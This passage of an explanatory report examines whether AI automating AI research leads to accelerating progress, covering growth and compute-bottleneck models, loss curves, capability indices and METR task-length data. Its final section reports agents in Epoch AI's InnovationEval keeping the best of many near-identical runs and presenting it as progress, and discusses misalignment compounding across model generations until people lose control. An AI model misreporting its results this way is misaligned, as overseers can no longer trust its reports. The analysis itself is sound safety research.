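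A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers may have depended on the extra chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scale and much smaller ones at small scale. If progress did depend on extra chips, r would be lower than the historical figures when the stock of chips is fixed. Most estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the growth model depends on how efficiently they can run copies of it.

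Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use, as well as new abilities that greater efficiency could not have given an older model. Eth and Davidson adjusted for these and made a best guess of 1 to 4, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and within the final range progress could either speed up or slow down.

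Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, turned Ho and Whitfill's estimates into a timetable. The averages over the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, enough to fit a year of progress at today's pace into about five weeks.

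This timetable depends on λ as well as on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers ever duplicate one another's work. With r unchanged, the 17 months become about 23 if λ is 1 and about 44 if it is 0.5. But Chan and colleagues assume that progress starts at today's pace. By their own estimate, full automation would immediately give one company the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, so the first doubling could take much less time.

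### When research needs chips as well as ideas

The model so far treats research as labour alone. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a laboratory can't copy chips the way it copies software. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often combine research labour L and computing for experiments K in the formula

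$$F = \left[\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where F is the effective research input and γ is the weight on computing. Set K, L and F to 1 today, then let L grow while K stays fixed. If σ is above 1, F grows without limit, because clever researchers can make up for missing experiments. If σ is below 1, F approaches a ceiling however many researchers there are.

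In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculated that with ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. This ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing have equal weight, it falls from 32 at σ = 0.83 to 2 at σ = 0.5. A 30-fold speed-up would be enormous, but it would fade as ideas got harder to find.

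Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when acceleration could continue with fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. A fixed team of human researchers would then also make accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

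They then tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Such a strong response to a change in relative prices suggests that one input can replace the other, and they estimated σ = 2.58.

In another version, they counted experiments near the size of a frontier model instead of raw computing. Frontier models grew so fast that one such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that researchers could not do without the experiments. This version gave an estimate of σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at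 which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu's only data on research computing was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance and may largely explain the estimate near zero. The estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89 when they priced computing differently.

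An obvious reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and the two versions also answer this differently. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, doubling S doubles the number of both experiments and AI researchers. F therefore doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition is again r > 1. But if experiments must keep up with the frontier, the gain disappears, because a laboratory that can train more efficiently also trains bigger models.

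Small experiments are sometimes enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. But in the growth model, a fixed ability to extrapolate raises the number of useful experiments only once. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as models grow.

Some discoveries may also be useless without more computing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing available for training, so progress with fixed chips would stop there. They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation for why past discoveries worked best at large scale. Computing was growing quickly, so researchers had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed amount of it.

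### Training runs and partial automation

Even an automated laboratory has to wait for its models to train, which can take three months or more at the frontier. If researchers use every gain in efficiency to train larger models, the wait never gets shorter. They could instead use part of the gain to shorten training. In Forethought's example, a laboratory with a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency could train a model with ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time. Post-training can also improve an existing model without a new pretraining run. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Chan and colleagues are less sure, because nobody has direct evidence of how much such workarounds can help.

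The growth model also assumes that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the earlier stage, when AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. Better technology lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. This share matters because the tasks complement one another. In the extreme case where research needs every task in a fixed proportion, people who have to do only a tenth of the tasks can support at most ten times as much research as when they did them all, no matter how many AI systems help.

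For research input to keep growing, the share of human-only tasks has to keep falling. If it falls by 0.5% for every 1% improvement in technology, each doubling of the technology raises research input by a factor of at most 1.41 in the fixed-proportion case. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, the growth rate then falls by about 19% per doubling, so progress slows even though r is 1.25. If the share fell twice as fast, and the AI systems kept pace, progress would speed up. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Davidson and others reach a similar result, that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks.

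Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each gain in capability has to help research before progress accelerates by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score described in the previous section. The condition is

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

where ε is the proportional rise in research input from one more ECI point, and 6.5 is roughly the number of points gained when training efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7. With r = 1, each point has to raise research input by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching between them would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

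To estimate how close the companies are to self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was still in doubt. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

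That conclusion could easily change with better data. They also cite an estimate that training efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs grew at the same rate as before, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below 9%. But the staff probably overestimated their gain, and the inputs may be growing faster, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

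It could also be that only some kinds of progress accelerate. Agents may get much better at tasks with a clear score, including improving algorithms, without getting much better at the less measurable work that most of the economy depends on. Cunningham and colleagues also expect growth spurts that end when the parts of training that AI can't improve dominate the total cost, as Amdahl's law implies.

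Most of these calculations hold the stock of chips fixed, which isolates the effect of software but is unrealistic. Developers earn more money from better models and can spend it on more chips and data. This loop is slower because factories and power stations take years to build, but it could sustain acceleration when software alone would not.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, brings several of these frictions into one model by following a small improvement through successive development cycles. In epidemiology, the reproduction number is how many people each infected person goes on to infect, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1. Burtsev defines a similar number for AI research:

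$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi\,a}{h}$$

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. The last term, h, is how much harder the same improvement makes further progress. (Burtsev writes h as σ, the letter used above for substitution.)

Suppose an improvement could make later research 30% more productive, but only half of that gain survives and further progress becomes 10% harder. The reproduction number is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.1, or 1.5, so the improvement adds more to research productivity than the extra difficulty takes away. If only a quarter of the gain survived, the number would be 0.75 and the effect would shrink with each cycle. The simple growth model is the special case in which capability is the logarithm of S and no gain is lost, so a equals λ, h equals β, and the reproduction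 number equals r.

The formula does not include the speed of research. A company that doubles its chips and staff may progress twice as fast, but each improvement still contributes the same amount to the next one and makes further progress harder by the same amount. A company with a reproduction number of 0.8 could progress very rapidly, but would slow down if it stopped adding resources. One with a number of 1.2 might progress slowly at first and then speed up without new resources. A steep rise in benchmark scores is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart.

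The delay between generations limits how quickly amplification can happen. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most half every six months, so it needs at least about ten months to double. More chips can't shorten this time unless they shorten the cycle.

Burtsev simulated five levels of feedback, with a six-month delay and a fixed limit on what the current approach to AI can achieve. The baseline has no feedback and reaches human-level general AI (AGI) after 24 years, in line with expert surveys that point to about 2050. Burtsev placed AGI halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80% of the way there.

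| Feedback strength a | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are not forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or h, and Burtsev chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. In the row where the number peaks at only 0.18, feedback never amplifies itself, yet it shortens the wait between AGI and superintelligence by 19 years. In every run where the number rises above 1, it later falls below 1 as the limit gets closer. A new approach to AI could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

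Companies can also amplify one another's progress. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers or staff who change jobs, the number for the pair is 1.1. Together they would form a self-amplifying loop, which a regulator who examined either company alone would not find.

### The case for rapid acceleration and the case against it

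Forethought's argument starts with the size of the AI workforce. The chips that train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach millions by the time AI could automate research. They guessed that this many AI researchers could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. If r then stayed above 1, doublings would eventually take only days. They thought such an explosion reasonably likely if people did nothing to prevent it, but were not confident.

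Chan and colleagues also think an explosion is possible, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. But it also includes Eth and Davidson, and both papers rely on Epoch AI's work for their estimates of r, so the papers don't independently confirm each other.

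Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, made the opposing case in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026. He accepted that AI was already improving AI and expected large gains that year. But he thought friction would build up as laboratories added more agents and computing, so progress would look more linear than exponential. He argued that agents do well at improving one score, whereas the best researchers balance many goals at once. He also argued that companies have to decide who gets expensive computing time, and that people will keep making those decisions.

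The disagreement is mostly about how much a million copies of a model would add to research. Eth and Davidson treat them as roughly equivalent to a million good researchers, if each copy can match one. Lambert expects the copies to have similar ideas and to wait for human direction, so the judgement of a few top researchers and the time needed for experiments would still limit the pace of progress. In the growth model, Lambert's view means that λ falls towards zero as the number of copies rises.

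The evidence is mixed. The Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong training soon converged on a few ideas unless people gave them different starting points, as Lambert would expect. Lambert also thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. Six months later, according to Sunehag, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, to prove a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Coordination on that scale is therefore possible, at least in mathematics, where agents can check one another's steps. But estimating λ also requires knowing how much less 1,000 agents would have achieved, which the result doesn't show.

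Lambert's prediction of linear progress also depends on what he is measuring. Cunningham and colleagues report that the ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, linear progress on that index would therefore mean exponential growth in efficiency, which is the r = 1 case, halfway between the two positions.

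AI experts and forecasters with strong records leaned towards the sceptics when METR surveyed them in August 2025. METR asked whether growth in effective computing, which combines chips and software, would triple in speed by 2029. The experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and the forecasters gave it 8%. Both groups answered before most of the automation described in the previous section had happened.

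The experts who attended a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were also divided. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop report published in January 2026, attributes their disagreement to different starting assumptions about how AI research works. It warns that new data might not settle the matter in advance, since people with different assumptions can interpret the same data differently.

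Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments to test some of those assumptions directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and computing each research team gets, using AI agents as the labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If labour and computing are strong complements, doubling only one should help very little.

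## Whether compounding shows up in measured progress

If better AI makes the next improvement in AI come sooner, measured progress in AI capability should keep accelerating. In November 2026, OpenAI published a series in which progress had sped up about sevenfold since early that year. Within two weeks, researchers at METR, Anthropic and elsewhere had offered explanations, several of which involve no compounding.

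### What compounding would look like

Suppose an index of AI capability normally rises by 8 points every six months. The table shows how many points it would gain under different conditions.

| What happens | 1st half-year | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A delayed scale-up arrives | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| A new training method doubles the pace | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
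| Gains compound, with each half-year 40% better than the last | 8 | 11 | 16 | 22 |

In the second half-year, the last three rows all look like an acceleration. Compounding becomes easy to recognise only in the fourth half-year, when the pace is still rising. Recognising it could take longer in practice, because real data are noisier and few models set new records. Extra computing power could produce any of these patterns, depending on when a company adds the chips. A change in the measure could too, for instance if developers start training on more material that resembles the test.

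AI could also produce the pattern in the third row. If coding agents made every researcher twice as productive and later agents added nothing more, progress would speed up once, and the reproduction number from the previous section could still be below 1.

### How pretraining loss works

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability p, and averages the results:

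$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Suppose an older model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or 0.77. If a newer model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.85, its loss is 0.63.

Small differences matter because they add up over a passage. A fall of 0.022 means the model gives a typical correct token about 2% more probability, which makes a 100-token passage nine times as probable. A fall of 0.156 means 17% more probability per token, which makes the passage about six million times as probable.

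Loss remains informative after models have solved most benchmarks, because they can nearly always predict text a little better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on other tasks. But they held the training data, the architecture and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) fixed, and they studied models before reinforcement learning. A comparison of commercial models from several years meets neither condition.

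### OpenAI's 13 models

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pachocki hoped laboratories would adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Two days later, a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimates of this ratio range from about 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

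Standard scaling laws would have led one to expect a slowdown. They have the form

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently the training uses it), E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the distance between L and E shrinks by the same proportion every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last.

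For loss to fall 7.1 times faster, the logarithm of C has to grow at least 7.1 times faster. If C had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, it would now have to grow about 18-fold a year. The sevenfold ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how fast OpenAI was scaling up before, and the company has not published how much computing it used for each model.

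Earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. OpenAI could thus already reach that level a year earlier by training a larger model, so some of the 2026 improvement only brought it back to that level.

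### Two years of research at once

This pattern fits an explanation from gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. gw writes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. In gw's account, OpenAI had now solved the problems and had plenty of chips, so it could train larger models in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, while outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

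A rough calculation shows how much hidden progress the explanation needs. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.117. Suppose that OpenAI's research was worth a steady x per year, but that for two years its models showed only 0.022 a year of this. If the whole backlog then arrived during those nine months, on top of the progress made in them,

$$0.75x + 2\,(x - 0.022) = 0.117$$

which gives x ≈ 0.059. Research at a steady pace, a little under three times what the models had been showing, could therefore produce the whole break. That makes gw's explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

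The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the break's beginning. If a large run takes three or four months, OpenAI had completed much of the research behind a March 2026 model by the end of 2025. Its agents' running hours first matched its employees' working hours in June 2026. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, as early as 2027. He probably would not place that burst in the future if he thought it explained the 2026 curve. Agents may still have helped with the later models in the series.

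Better training data is another possible explanation. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so putting more code into the training mix could lower that loss without improving the model as much elsewhere.

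The measure may also exaggerate the contrast. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one generally cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. If OpenAI did not correct for this, some progress before 2026 is missing from its series. The sample of code was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

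### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a loss curve for the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The curve runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic used different data and units from the other company, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

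Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. gw's explanation, a delay at OpenAI, would predict a smaller change at Anthropic, but it can't explain why Anthropic's progress sped up at all. Either AI assistance or a larger training budget could explain that.

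### Same loss, different capability

Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes current models useful. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, and by the conversion used in the previous section it corresponds to about a 29-fold improvement in training efficiency.

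In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's index, the MCI, shows a break in trend at that time. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that a model's score depends both on how well it predicts each token and on how much it gains from writing more tokens, for example by reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between these two abilities. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model can score well through either ability.

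On this account, OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 improved mostly by using extra tokens better, and later models have improved more through better prediction. For the combined score to rise steadily throughout, gains from longer reasoning would have to slow down just as pretraining sped up. That would be something of a coincidence, though a company could cause it by moving staff and chips from one kind of training to the other. METR presents the account as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports. One way to test the hypothesis would be to give all the models the same small number of output tokens. If it is right, OpenAI's scores should then show a break in early 2026.

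### Capability indices

The indices do show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, then compared how well each curve predicted results from the following six months. The curves included a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's measure of task length and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, described the data best overall. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

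A single change of slope in 2024 looks more like the effect of a new training method than of compounding. Agents were also too weak then to have done much of the research. But several curves that bend upwards fitted nearly as well, so the data don't rule out a pace that keeps rising. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so models have less chance to benefit from skills recently learned through reinforcement learning. It covers only about a year of models from before the change, though.

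Part of the speed-up may be temporary. Reinforcement learning used to take up a small share of training computation, so developers could increase it much faster than total training computation. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

The best evidence that AI itself has sped up AI progress comes from Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside researchers interview staff and see internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing and unreleased models. METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.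 Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's staff had not expected so much acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says this version probably contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's version. He thinks Anthropic's version is therefore better for spotting a feedback loop, since coding agents do the work that would drive one.

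The released models alone are consistent with one sudden improvement at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace otherwise. Mowshowitz points out that this pattern no longer fits once unreleased models are included. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. The jump could reflect Mythos being a larger kind of model, which would leave less acceleration to attribute to AI. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as released ones, and dprkay thinks they are versions of the same pretrained models. If so, they add little independent evidence.

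The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises a more general objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024. The industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models also sped up about twofold, but in late 2025, and progress at each company was roughly linear before and after its speed-up. If AI assistance had added to the gain from reasoning models, the leading models should by now be improving at about four times the original pace, and they are not. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

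This is a serious alternative, but the dates are a problem for it. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that reasons at length, in February 2025, well before its trend changed, so the delay would have to come from scaling up the training. METR saw Anthropic's figures for reinforcement learning and computing, which should have helped it recognise such a delay, and still credited AI with most of the change. Readers can't tell how it weighed the two explanations, because the relevant figures are not public.

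### The length of tasks

METR also measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the time horizon of the leading models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

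The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR had just expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228. With the old collection, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, so the trend steepened even though the models had not changed.

An hour of human time may not always represent the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress could appear to accelerate as models pass through the easy range.

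METR's figures suggest that this was not the main cause, because progress was faster after models had left the easy range. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 60, doubling about every five and a half months. It then reached 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November, with a doubling time of less than four months. But the uncertainty is large. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were 170 minutes, the bottom of METR's range, the later doublings would have taken six months each and the acceleration would disappear.

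The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. Individual horizons changed considerably, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because the doubling time depends on the ratio between horizons, so an error that shortens every human time by the same factor cancels out. But a bias that grows with difficulty would not cancel. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR estimates.

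### Why measurement is getting harder

By January, METR had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not complete. When a model passes nearly every task, its horizon depends on a few failures. METR had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, so one extra success changes the pass rate on them by three percentage points. It had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest, because paying skilled people to spend days on a test is expensive.

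For its fourth-quarter update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse when a task calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

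These tasks are closer to what people still do at the laboratories, but progress on them is hard to track. Human experts have to grade them, and experts disagree. A score of zero also can't show whether models are getting closer to a useful design. The horizon could therefore keep doubling on tasks with automatic checks while the judgement that research also needs changes little, and an index built mostly from such tasks would not show that gap.

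### Discoveries in public

Another approach is to count the discoveries AI helps people make. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR analysis from August, looked for changes in the pace of discovery since January 2026. The clearest were in computer security. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. Disclosures for OpenSSL, an encryption library, rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and AI had found at least 18 of those. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though METR found this harder to measure.

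METR examined seven series of improvements to algorithms and found no clear speedup in any of them. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 Elo points a year from better software since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. Gurobi, which sells software for planning and scheduling problems, made its program 13% faster in 2022 and 0.6% faster in 2025. AI agents have set records in two contests for training small models quickly, but not by unusually large margins.

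Compounding would depend on discoveries of this kind, so their steady pace is evidence against it. But the evidence is weak, because people have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities with AI and may have spent much less on chess programs. Laboratories also have good reason to keep better training methods secret, so a laboratory could be finding them faster every month without affecting these public records.

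### What would settle the cause

The evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence that AI caused it.

| Series | Has progress sped up? | Is AI the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Yes, since early 2026, after a long stall | Probably not at first, possibly for later models |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Probably, but by less | Unknown |
| Epoch's index for the whole industry | Yes, in 2024, with no further break in early 2026 | Unlikely for 2024 |
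| Anthropic's version of the index | Yes, about twofold since late 2025 | METR thinks mostly yes, on largely unpublished evidence |
| Task length | Probably, since 2023 or 2024 | Unlikely at first, unknown since |
| Public records for algorithms | Not clearly | No sign of it |

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss plotted against training computation instead of dates. If the recent models lie on the same curve as the old ones, OpenAI only used more computation. If they lie well below the curve, OpenAI's methods or data improved. The company could separate the effects of methods and data by training small models with each year's methods on each year's data, as Patel and Han did with public methods and data. The date it settled each training recipe would show which agents were available to help.

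A laboratory could measure how much the agents contribute by giving its newest model to some randomly chosen research teams months before the others, then comparing how much each group improves training efficiency with the same computing power. Repeating this with every new model would also test for compounding. The gains are compounding if each new model speeds up research by more than the last one did, and by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further advances. If the advantage stays the same size, AI is useful for research but its benefits do not compound.

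## How faults pass from one generation of models to the next

When each model helps to build the next, it can pass on faults as well as abilities. One such fault is misalignment, which is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended, such as presenting a failed experiment as a success. In its June essay on AI building itself, Anthropic raised the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

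A fault compounds in this way only if several things happen in turn. A model with the fault does work that shapes its successor, such as writing training data, grading answers, programming or research. The people and programs that check this work miss the effects of the fault. The successor then acquires the fault and passes it on in the same way. Preventing any one of these steps is enough to stop it, so developers can look for faults before a model starts such work, keep the model away from the most sensitive parts, check the results more carefully, or train the successor in a way that doesn't carry the fault over.

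Current models clearly have faults. For example, both agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval test kept the best of many nearly identical training runs and presented the result as progress. A laboratory that trained a new model on such write-ups would be teaching it to do the same. It is harder to establish how much of a fault survives training and checking.

### Growth and decay over generations

Suppose that each faulty piece of work by one generation would lead to *a* faulty pieces by the next if nobody checked anything, and that checks catch a share *c* of them. The fault rate q then changes by the same factor every generation:

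$$q_{n+1} = a\,(1-c)\,q_n$$

If a is 2, the factor is 0.8 when checks catch 60% of the faults and 1.2 when they catch 40%. The table starts with 10 faults per 10,000 tasks.

| Generation | Checks catch 60% (factor 0.8) | Checks catch 40% (factor 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 5th | 3.3 | 25 |
| 10th | 1.1 | 62 |
| 20th | 0.1 | 383 |

Each generation also introduces faults it did not inherit from its predecessor. If b of these get through each time and the factor k = a(1 − c) is below 1, the fault rate settles at b/(1 − k) instead of falling to zero. With k = 0.8 and two new faults per 10,000 tasks, it settles at 10 per 10,000. If k is above 1, the rate keeps growing however small b is, until faults become so common that somebody notices or the model stops being useful.

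The factor would vary among real faults. Imperfect copying weakens a fault, so the factor usually exceeds 1 only if something in training favours the fault. A fault that lowers test scores will tend to disappear, while one that raises them will spread. In Zhou's experiment with a model that judged its own answers, for example, training favoured wrong answers that looked right.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

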